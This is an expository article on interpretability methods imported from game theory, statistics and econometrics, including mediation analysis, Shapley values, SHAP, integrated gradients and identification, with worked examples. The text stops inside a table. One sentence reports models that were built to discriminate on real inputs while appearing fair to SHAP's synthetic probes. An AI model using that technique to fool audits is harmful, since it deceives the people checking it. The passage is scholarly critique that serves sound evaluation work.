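# Methods imported into AI interpretability from economics, statistics and the social sciences

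## What was borrowed, and the ideas needed to judge it

Interpretability research explains a trained AI model's outputs in terms of its inputs, its internal parts or its training data. Evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, usually with a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. Researchers in both areas have borrowed many of their tools from older disciplines. They took the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, mediation analysis from psychology and epidemiology, influence functions and significance tests from statistics, quasi-experimental designs from econometrics, and item response theory and construct validity from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits.

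Mediation analysis splits the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. The computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrated it in 2001 with a drug whose side effect leads patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated a neuron in OpenAI's language model GPT-2 as the mediator, the role aspirin plays in Pearl's example. Given the words "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of about 0.22 to "she" as the next word and 0.03 to "he", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. The total effect, measured as the proportional change in the ratio, was therefore 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To isolate one neuron, they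 left "nurse" in the prompt, set that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man", and measured the change in the ratio. This change is the neuron's indirect effect, the part of the effect that passes through the mediator. Much of the effect passed through a fairly small proportion of the model's parts.

A benchmark for gender bias could have reported only the ratio, which measures what the model does. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations of why the model behaves that way could also serve as evaluation, if interpretability researchers made claims that others can falsify and reproduce. The reason matters most when one behaviour can have several causes. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may depend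 on some internal concept of toxicity, or on a superficial correlate such as the mention of a demographic group. Either kind of model could score well on a list of toxic requests, but only one that relies on the concept of toxicity is likely to behave sensibly on new requests.

### How a transformer language model computes

Most of the methods described below apply to transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation in the order it happens.

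The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a vector (a long list of numbers) learned in training. The model uses these vectors to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write text, it picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

The model turns the embeddings into a prediction through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a feed-forward network. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At a given position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, forms a weighted mix of the vectors there, and transforms the result. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", a head that puts most of its weight on "nurse" brings information about the nurse to the position of "she".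 The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. An activation is any number, or vector of numbers, that a part of the model produces while processing an input. Many researchers use "neuron" for a single number in such a vector.

No part overwrites the work of the parts before it. Each one adds its output to a running total at its position, the residual stream. If x(l) is the total after layer l, then

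x(l) = x(l−1) + (sum of the heads' outputs in layer l) + (feed-forward output of layer l).

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the total into a score for every vocabulary item, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the stream is the only channel through which parts of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions.

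Because the parts' outputs are added together, a researcher can split the score of a predicted word into one direct contribution from each part. This split omits the effects a part has through later parts, which also take in what it added. Ferrando and colleagues show this with a toy model of two layers, each with one simplified head. Four paths lead from input to output: one past both heads, one through only the first, one through only the second, and one through the first and then the second. The first head's full effect includes that last path, so it depends on what the second head does. The residual stream also carries information past every part, so if a researcher disables a head, later parts can still use what earlier parts wrote.

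### Where the methods came from

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008) describes it as an advance assessment of a player's prospects in a game with several players, and notes applications in economics and politics. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), Štrumbelj and Kononenko treated the features of an input as the players and a model's prediction as the payoff. They wanted to fix methods that masked one feature at a time and so could rate two redundant features as both unimportant. They note that Keinan and colleagues had already used the value in 2004 to locate functions in biological and artificial networks. Lundberg and Lee introduced the best-known version, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that six existing methods of feature attribution, which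 divides a model's output for one input among that input's features, shared a single mathematical form.

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) used a technique that Cook and Weisberg had described for statisticians in 1980. They used it to estimate how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing, because retraining the model once for each example would have taken far too much computation.

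Interpretability researchers cite a case in which significance tests were misused. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts how Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009 and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, without a correction for the number of tests, identified regions of the fish's brain as predicting emotion. The salmon served as a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism the researcher is looking for. For AI, the usual null model is a network with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues used one in 2018 and found that saliency maps, images that mark the pixels behind a prediction, could look plausible even after they had randomized the network's weights.

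| Method | Home field | Founding work | First notable use on AI models | Question for the AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Cooperative game theory | Shapley, 1953 | Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010; SHAP by Lundberg and Lee, 2017 | How much did each feature contribute to this prediction? |
| Mediation analysis | Psychology, epidemiology | Robins and Greenland, 1992; Pearl, 2001 | Vig and colleagues, 2020 | Which internal parts carry an input's effect to the output? |
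| Influence functions | Robust statistics | Cook and Weisberg, 1980 | Koh and Liang, 2017 | Which training examples are responsible for this prediction? |
| Significance tests against a null model | Statistics, neuroscience | Bennett and colleagues' salmon, 2009 (the cautionary case) | Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Would the method report the same thing where there is nothing to find? |

The remaining imports come from fields that study people. Quasi-experimental designs let econometricians estimate causal effects from events that nobody deliberately randomised. In AI, they can be used to estimate how a stretch of training affected a model without training it again. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It can be applied to benchmarks by treating AI models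 as the test-takers. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept its makers say it measures, such as reasoning in the case of a benchmark with "reasoning" in its name.

### Estimand, estimator and identification

The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), a popular account of that year's economics award, works through the example of how much a year of schooling adds to a person's earnings. Among American men born in the 1930s, those with one more year of education earned on average 7 percent more.

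The estimand is the quantity the researcher wants, here the change in earnings that an extra year of school would cause. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article in the *American Sociological Review*, advises researchers to state it in terms that don't depend on any statistical model. The estimator is the procedure that turns data into a number. Comparing average earnings across levels of schooling is one estimator, and it gives the 7 percent. But people with a talent for study may also have a talent for work, and would have earned more anyway. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but it would not separate the effect of schooling from the effect of talent.

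Identification is the argument that the available data, together with stated assumptions, fix the estimand uniquely. Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger made such an argument in 1991. All American children born in a given calendar year started school on the same date, but they could leave on turning 16 or 17, depending on the state. Those born early in the year could therefore leave with less schooling, and on average they had less schooling and earned less as adults. Since chance decides when in the year a person is born, Angrist and Krueger could attribute the difference in earnings to the difference in schooling. In its simplest form, the estimator divides the earnings difference by the schooling difference. Their estimate was 9 percent per year of school, higher than the raw association of 7 percent, which surprised people who had expected talent to inflate the raw association.

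The argument assumes that season of birth affects earnings only through schooling, and earnings data cannot confirm this. If children born in winter came from poorer families, the estimator would attribute to schooling a difference caused by family background. Even if the assumption holds, the 9 percent applies only to people who left school because the rule allowed it. Angrist and Guido Imbens showed in the mid-1990s that such a design recovers the effect only for people whose behaviour the natural experiment changed. The estimate is therefore of little use for predicting how schooling affects the earnings of students who were always going to university.

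The same distinctions apply inside a network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) considers a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations in one layer of a model, such as whether the model will refuse a request. If the probe is accurate, refusal is decodable from that layer. But changing the layer might not change the refusal, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both. Talent plays the same role in the schooling data. When several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, the estimand is non-identifiable, and the most a researcher can report is the set of explanations that fit.

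Joshi and colleagues sort claims by Pearl's "causal ladder". The lowest rung covers associations, the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as what a model would have done with a particular prompt if a certain activation had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above.

Economists now expect an author to name the identification strategy at the start of a paper. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for the same practice in ten papers on the internal mechanisms of networks. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Eight fully or partly substituted a validation score for the missing argument, for instance by reporting that a proposed mechanism reproduces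 the model's behaviour as if that showed it to be the cause. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, so the counts do not measure how common these patterns are. Their second audit, of thirty papers, adds less than its size suggests, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details and could not have seen a section on assumptions in the body of a paper. The case for disclosure does not depend on the sample size, because a reader who isn't told the assumptions cannot tell what would count against a causal claim.

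### How a network differs from a society

Economists rely on comparisons based on birthdays and state borders because they cannot observe the same person under two different conditions. A researcher with access to a model's weights nearly can. She can run a prompt, run it again with one activation changed and everything else fixed, and compare the results. In the drug example, nobody can give a patient the placebo along with exactly the amount of aspirin he would have taken on the drug. Vig and colleagues did the equivalent in a model, one neuron at a time.

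Null models are also easy to make. On sentences about occupations, Vig and colleagues measured an average total effect of about 112 in the small version of GPT-2, and 0.117 in a copy with random weights. Both had the same architecture, so the comparison ties the bias to training. Economists cannot make an equivalent control for a country. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that interpretability is better placed than other sciences, because researchers have full access to the system and can intervene anywhere in it.

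Researchers have this freedom much more with the finished network than with its history. To learn what a model would have been like without certain training data, they have to train it again, which is rarely affordable for a large model. Influence functions and the econometric designs are both meant to avoid that cost, and both rely on assumptions to do so.

The other difficulty is that a network's variables come without names or units. Years of schooling and dollars of income have known meanings before a study starts, but a single neuron may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, as in an example from Mueller and colleagues. A vector of n activations can also represent many more than n concepts, each as a direction (a weighted combination of neurons). Even the axes can be arbitrary. Ferrando and colleagues point out that in a purely linear network, one can rotate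 a layer's activations and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing any output. The nonlinear step inside a feed-forward network breaks this symmetry, which makes its neurons more likely to be individually meaningful but doesn't guarantee that they are.

An interpretability researcher has to choose her variables before she can study them: whole layers, heads, neurons, or directions, of which there are infinitely many. When she replaces one vector with another, she knows the exact numerical change but may not know what it means, unlike an economist who says that schooling rose by a year.

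### Three questions for any import

Judging a borrowed method starts with establishing what it estimated in its original field, and under which assumptions. It often estimated less than its reputation suggests, as with the 9 percent figure.

Those assumptions do not hold for deep networks. Koh and Liang derived their formula for a model whose parameters are at the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss, an error surface shaped like a single bowl. A deep network's loss surface does not have this shape, and developers often stop training before the model reaches any minimum. Koh and Liang acknowledged this, and found in tests that the approximation could still be informative. A method can work even when its assumptions fail, but the support for it is then experimental, and researchers have to test it again on networks of other kinds and sizes.

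An estimate may not measure what its users want to know, and better estimation cannot fix that. Suppose a researcher disables a circuit, a subset of a model's parts and connections that she proposes as the mechanism of one behaviour, and refusals stop on every prompt she tries. She has measured the effect of that edit on those prompts, perhaps very precisely, but a developer may want to know whether the model will refuse a new kind of attack, which is a different question.

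## Shapley values: from sharing a payoff to explaining a prediction

Game theory assumes that players can put a value on every prospect they might face. In his 1953 paper *A value for n-person games*, Shapley observed that playing a game is one such prospect, and he set out to determine what it is worth to each player. He assumed, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had in their theory, that players can transfer utility to one another as they can money, that they cooperate, and that a list of what each possible group of players could obtain adequately describes the game.

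Such a group is a coalition, and v(S) is the payoff that coalition S can obtain, with v = 0 for the empty coalition. All n players together obtain v(N). Dividing it is difficult because a player's contribution depends on who else is there. Shapley's solution amounts to imagining that the players arrive one by one in a random order, and that each receives the amount by which the payoff rises on her arrival. Her Shapley value is the average of that amount over all orders:

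φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not include player i. The last bracket is what i adds to S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, arrive before i.

To explain a prediction, a researcher treats the input's features as the players. Suppose a model scores a loan application using the applicant's income and debt. Its output is 10 with neither feature known, 30 with income alone, 20 with debt alone and 60 with both. The payoff to divide is the rise of 50, from 10 to 60.

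| Order of arrival | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 20 | 30 |
| Debt, then income | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

Income gets 30 and debt gets 20, which add up to 50.

### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Other rules would also divide the 50. Shapley argued for his from axioms, which later authors usually present as four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N).
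- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are merged by adding their payoffs, each player's share is the sum of her shares in the two.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. The proof breaks a game into simple games. In each, one group earns a fixed sum if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Players outside the group are null players and members are interchangeable, so the members must split the sum equally. Additivity then fixes the shares in the original game. The loan example breaks into 20 for income, 10 for debt, and another 20 that appears only when both are known. The last 20 is an interaction effect, and each feature gets half of it.

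The theorem takes the payoffs as given, so it cannot establish whether 30 was the right output for "income alone". The equal split of the interaction comes from the axioms, not from evidence about how the model combines income and debt.

Additivity is the hardest axiom to defend for predictions. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, wrote that it "makes little intuitive sense" in their setting, since multiplying every payoff by a constant would have to multiply every feature's influence by the same constant. They relied instead on a proof by Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, which had replaced additivity and the null-player axiom with strong monotonicity. This axiom requires that a player who adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another receive at least as large a share. Only the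 Shapley value satisfies strong monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry together. Young's proof gives a better reason for using the Shapley value, but the formula is the same, so the value is still additive.

### From regression to single predictions

Statisticians were using this average before they connected it with game theory. When the predictors in a linear regression are correlated, the variation that one of them explains depends on which others are already in the regression. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, traces a solution to Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who in 1980 proposed adding the predictors one at a time and averaging each one's contribution over all orders. Several others reinvented it, including Chevan and Sutherland in 1991. According to Pintér's *Regression games*, Chevan and Sutherland did not recognise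 it as the Shapley value, and Stufken pointed out the connection a year later. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, started from game theory. They wanted a measure of importance that stayed consistent under multicollinearity, where strong correlations among predictors distort the coefficients.

In these regressions the players are the predictors, and the payoff is the share of the outcome's variance that a set of predictors explains. Pintér showed that the Shapley value is still the only solution that satisfies Young's axioms on the narrower class of games that regressions generate. A uniqueness theorem about all games does not guarantee this.

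Grömping works out what the average estimates and shows that a predictor with a coefficient of zero can still receive a share. Suppose two predictors each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and their coefficients are 1 and 0. By her formula, the predictor with the zero coefficient receives an eighth of the explained variance. It explains a quarter of that variance when it enters first and nothing when it enters second, so its share doesn't violate the null-player axiom. Whether an eighth is sensible depends on causes that the regression does not reveal. Grömping argues that there is no reason to give the predictor zero if it influences the outcome through the other one, but that zero is far more reasonable if it is merely a consequence of the other one.

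Regression importance describes a model's fit to a whole dataset, but Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the same formula to single predictions. In 2009 they had retrained the classifier on every subset of features, which required the training data and a lot of computation. In 2010 they kept one trained classifier and simulated a missing feature by averaging the prediction over that feature's possible values.

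They illustrated the benefit with the expression "1 OR 1", which is true if either value is 1. For someone who knows neither value, the probability that the result is 1 is 3/4. Learning either value raises this probability to 1, and learning the other then adds nothing. Masking one value at a time therefore shows no change, but averaging each value's contribution over the two orders of learning them gives each value 1/8, which together account for the rise of 1/4.

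With n features there are 2^n coalitions, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the average by sampling. To estimate one feature's value, they drew a random order of the features and a random input, then made two copies of that input. In both copies, they replaced the values of all features earlier in the order with those from the input being explained. In one copy, they also replaced the value of the feature of interest. The difference between the predictions for the two copies is one sample. They calculated that, in the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature keep 99 percent of estimates within 0.01 of the true value, however many features there are. The total work therefore grows in proportion to the number of features instead of doubling with each one. Even so, explaining one prediction of a boosted classifier took more than an hour on a laptop for a medical dataset with 279 features.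 In a 2014 version, they filled in the hidden features with samples from the training data.

Datta and colleagues approached the problem through auditing. They imagined a moving company whose hiring system receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift weights, which are correlated. To find out which one the system uses, an auditor replaces one with a random draw and keeps the other unchanged. If randomising gender does not change how many women the system approves, gender had no influence on that result, even though it correlates with the decisions.

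Datta and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, changing any one feature alone had no effect on the prediction. They therefore randomised sets of features and combined the results with the Shapley value, which political scientists had used to measure voting power. In an American presidential election, for example, California has many electors, but a swing state such as Pennsylvania tends to have more power to change the result.

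### What SHAP added

Lundberg and Lee presented *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), the forerunner of SHAP, as an extension of Štrumbelj's method. Much of their contribution concerned methods that had no connection with game theory, such as LIME and DeepLIFT. LIME perturbs an input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. DeepLIFT compares a network's activations with those on a reference input and passes the differences back to the features.

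The form that Lundberg and Lee found these methods to share is

g(z) = φ(0) + φ(1)z(1) + … + φ(M)z(M),

where z(i) is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. They called this class additive feature attribution. For the loan, the Shapley version is 10 + 30 × income + 20 × debt. It gives the correct output when both features are present or both are missing. With income alone it gives 40, although the model's output is 30, because an additive formula has no term for an interaction.

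They then asked for three properties. Local accuracy requires the formula to match the model's output on the input being explained. Missingness requires a missing feature to have zero attribution. Consistency is close to Young's strong monotonicity: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before alongside every set of other features, its attribution must not fall. Within the additive class, only Shapley values have all three properties, so LIME with its original weights must violate local accuracy or consistency.

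This result, like Shapley's, depends on a fixed value function, the rule that gives the model's output when only some features are known. Lundberg and Lee chose the model's expected output given the known features. They simplified the calculation by assuming that features are independent, a choice researchers have since disputed.

Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose estimator, keeps LIME's regression and changes its weights. Each data point is a coalition of features along with the model's output for it. A coalition of s features out of M gets the weight

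(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, which forces the formula to be exact for them. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five.

The loan example shows why a regression can recover the average over orders. The infinite weights fix φ(0) at 10 and make the two attributions add up to 50. Attributions of 20 for income and 10 for debt would match the outputs with one feature known, but they fall 20 short of that total. Since the two coalitions have equal weight, the least-squares solution raises each attribution by 10, which gives 30 and 20, as before.

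An exact answer still requires all 2^M coalitions. In practice, researchers fit the regression to a sample of them, and each model evaluation helps to estimate every feature's value. In tests on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one with 100, Lundberg and Lee got more accurate estimates from fewer evaluations than with the earlier sampling method. While preparing the paper, they discovered that econometricians had published an equivalent minimisation problem in 1988.

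They also tested whether Shapley values match human judgements of credit. In one task, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if she had both, and 0 if she had neither. In another, three men earned a profit equal to the highest of their quiz scores. They scored 5, 4 and 0, which gives Shapley values of 3, 2 and 0. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the alternatives. This supports Shapley values as an intuitive way to share credit. But the participants knew the rules of these small games, so the result is weaker evidence that Shapley values help people understand a model whose rules they don't know.

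For models made of decision trees, which are common in finance and medicine, Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced a faster algorithm in 2018, called TreeSHAP. It follows the input's path at branches that test a known feature. When the feature is unknown, it follows both paths and weights them by the share of training examples that took each. TreeSHAP avoids repeating this for every coalition by tracking how many coalitions of each size reach each leaf. Its running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the tree's depth, and it computes exact Shapley values for this value function. Because Shapley values are additive, when a model's output is the sum of hundreds of trees, a feature's value is the sum of its values in the separate trees.

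### Integrated gradients and the sharing of costs

Researchers at Google imported a related method from economics in the same year as SHAP. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) had extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. Economists were using such games to model mass phenomena. They also applied the idea to sharing a project's cost among participants who each demand some amount of it. The method divides each participant's demand into tiny units and charges each unit the extra cost it causes, averaged over stages at which everyone's demand has grown by the same proportion.

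Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replaced the cost function with a network F and the demands with its input x. They called the method integrated gradients. It requires a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. Feature i receives

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

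The derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which the output changes with feature i. The integral averages this rate along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that corresponds to efficiency in Shapley values.

The gradient at the input can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, which suggests x does not matter. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the function's total change.

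Integrated gradients and ordinary Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For example, a model might output the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Raising either number alone leaves the output at 0, so the Shapley value splits the credit equally. But along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the first number is always the smaller, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues called preferring either answer "somewhat subjective".

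"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives practical reasons for preferring integrated gradients to Shapley values. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so adding them one at a time in just one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Integrated gradients usually needed between 20 and 300 gradient calculations to get within 5 percent of its exact result. Shapley calculations also feed the network mixtures of the input and the baseline, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

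Researchers have used integrated gradients to find real faults in networks. One network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they sought, used the name "charles" as a cue for a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, which Sundararajan and colleagues traced to a flaw in the architecture. These discoveries are better evidence for the method than its original uniqueness claims, to which other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new proofs, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method within a specified class that satisfies a different set of axioms.

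### Training examples, neurons and tokens as players

The players in the formula can also be training examples instead of features. The payoff can then be the accuracy of a model trained on a given subset of them, and an example's Shapley value is its average contribution to that accuracy. Computing these values directly requires training another model for every coalition. Researchers have avoided this by using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs no training because it labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored examples. They can compute Shapley values for this classifier in polynomial time, without going through every coalition.

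If the players are neurons, as in the work of Keinan and colleagues, the payoff can be the network's performance when only some of them are working. The Shapley value then gives a neuron credit even if another neuron can take over its work. Disabling neurons one at a time might miss such a neuron, just as hiding one value at a time fails on "1 OR 1".

With language models, the players are often the tokens of the prompt. *TokenShapley* (2025) aims to identify which tokens in a supplied text support a model's answer. It adapts the nearest-neighbour shortcut by retrieving context tokens according to the similarity of their embeddings and computing exact Shapley values for a weighted nearest-neighbour model, without random sampling. Because the values are computed for the nearest-neighbour model, they explain the language model only to the extent that both models rely on the same tokens.

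*Shapley in Context* (2026) applies Shapley values to language models that assess financial text, filling in missing parts of the input from a baseline. When the output is a measure of risk, the attributions divide that risk among its sources in the text. The paper proves that the attributions satisfy axioms drawn from financial intuition, including forms of monotonicity, and illustrates them with examples. It also identifies the amount of computation required as a notable limitation. A sentence of 30 tokens has more than a billion coalitions, and a large model must be run on each one.

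## Whether Shapley values measure what users of explanations want to know

In a cooperative game, v(S) is what the members of coalition S can obtain without the other players. Most prediction models, however, cannot run with a feature missing. A credit model that reads income and debt needs a number for each. Anyone computing Shapley values for such a model therefore has to decide what it outputs when a feature is "absent", and Shapley's axioms do not determine that output.

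### Two ways to leave a feature out

The two common ways of handling absent features both average the model's output over values those features might take, but they differ in which values they include. Let x be the input being explained, x(S) its known features, and X a random draw from the data.

- Conditional value function: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X(S) = x(S) ]. The average covers only cases that share the known values.
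- Interventional value function: v(S) = E[ f(x(S), X(rest)) ]. The known values stay fixed, and the rest come from the data at large, whether or not they fit with the known values.

The choice matters when features are correlated. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, but x2 is an exact copy of x1 in the data. Both average 0, and both equal 10 for the person whose prediction needs explaining.

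| Known features | Conditional output | Interventional output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 10 | 10 |
| x2 | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Under the conditional version, whichever feature is added first contributes 10 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 5. Under the interventional version, setting x2 never changes the output, so x1 gets all 10.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function, but Kernel SHAP approximates the interventional one because it assumes independent features, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. TreeSHAP is closer to the conditional version, but a tree that never splits on x2 contains no information about how x2 relates to x1, so TreeSHAP would not give x2 half the credit either. Readers of a SHAP value therefore need to know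 which software produced it.

The argument for the conditional version is that models can use information indirectly. In redlining, lenders used an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. If a model reads only the neighbourhood, the interventional version would give race no credit, while the conditional version could reveal the connection. Merrick and Taly (2019), however, found it paradoxical to credit a feature that the model does not use. An engineer who wants to know which columns affect the output has good reason to agree with them. The conditional version also cannot distinguish a harmful proxy from a harmless correlation.

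Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 because each version has its own problems. An exact conditional calculation requires a separate probability distribution for every subset of features, so in practice someone has to model the data as well as the predictor. The results also depend on which columns count as players. In the loan model from the previous section, with outputs of 10, 30, 20 and 60, income received 30 and debt 20. Adding a second column that duplicates debt changes no predictions, but under the conditional version income's share rises to 33.3 and each debt column gets 8.3, so debt's total falls from 20 to 16.7. If one of two identical columns were a protected characteristic and the other were not, two auditors who listed different columns would report different amounts of influence.

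The interventional version must run the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the other two. Fixing the first two and drawing the third at random produces inputs that break this rule, and the model has learned little about such inputs. In the copied-feature example, the formula 3·x1 − 2·x2 gives the same output as x1 for every real person, but its interventional attributions are 30 and −20, while those for x1 are 10 and 0. These numbers describe the formula correctly, but they depend on its outputs for combinations that no real person has. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates, so that the explanations made the models look fair.

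The conditional version of Shapley values measures how knowing a feature's value changes the expected output, while the interventional version measures how setting that value changes it. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the game doesn't suit the purposes people use it for, and advise against Shapley explanations except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation. They also cite research on what people expect from an explanation to argue that a list of additive shares is not a natural way to meet those expectations.

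### Predicting what happens when a feature changes

People often consult an explanation to find out how a model's output would change if its input were different. A rejected applicant, for example, wants to know whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot, in general, be used to answer such questions.

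Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness, which is Shapley's efficiency axiom, means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline (a dataset or a single reference input). Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

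Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. She must use the attributions to choose between two descriptions of how the output behaves when one feature moves a little from its current value, such as "rises" and "falls". Her specificity is the probability that she keeps the first description when it is true, and her sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all models that fit the true description. Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects the first description at random with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, for a total of 1. The theorem shows that no way of reading the attributions can achieve a higher total.

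Suppose a model adds up one function per feature, and an applicant has a credit score of 700 against a baseline of 600. Linearity and completeness together imply that the credit score's attribution equals its function's value at 700 minus the value at 600. In one model, the function rises steadily from 60 to 70 over that range and keeps rising. In another, it rises from 60 to 75 at a credit score of 690, then falls to 70 at 700 and keeps falling. Both models give the credit score an attribution of +10, but raising it further helps the applicant only in the first.

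The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously in a neighbourhood of its current value, and some of the baseline must lie outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must include many piecewise-linear functions that agree near the input but differ elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

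A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature will increase the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that changing the feature will have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

This is a worst-case result, and a user who knows more about her model may do better. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets. For very small changes, the plain gradient is more reliable because it does not depend on a distant baseline. For larger changes, they recommend changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary. This answers the applicant's question directly,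 though changing one feature at a time would still show no effect for either input in "1 OR 1".

### Irrelevant features with higher scores

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva compare Shapley values with a definition of relevance taken from logic. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose present values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They show that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero one.

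*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) analyzes a small classifier with three features. If x1 = 1, it outputs class 1. If x1 = 0, it outputs class 0 unless x3 = 1, in which case it outputs class 4 or 7, depending on x2. The input to explain is x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 2, for which the output is class 1. Since x1 = 1 guarantees that output, x1 is the only relevant feature.

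To calculate its Shapley value, they treat the class labels as numbers and average them over all possible inputs, with each input equally likely.

| Already known | Average output | Output once x1 is known | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 |
| x2 | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
| x3 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 |
| x2 and x3 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 |

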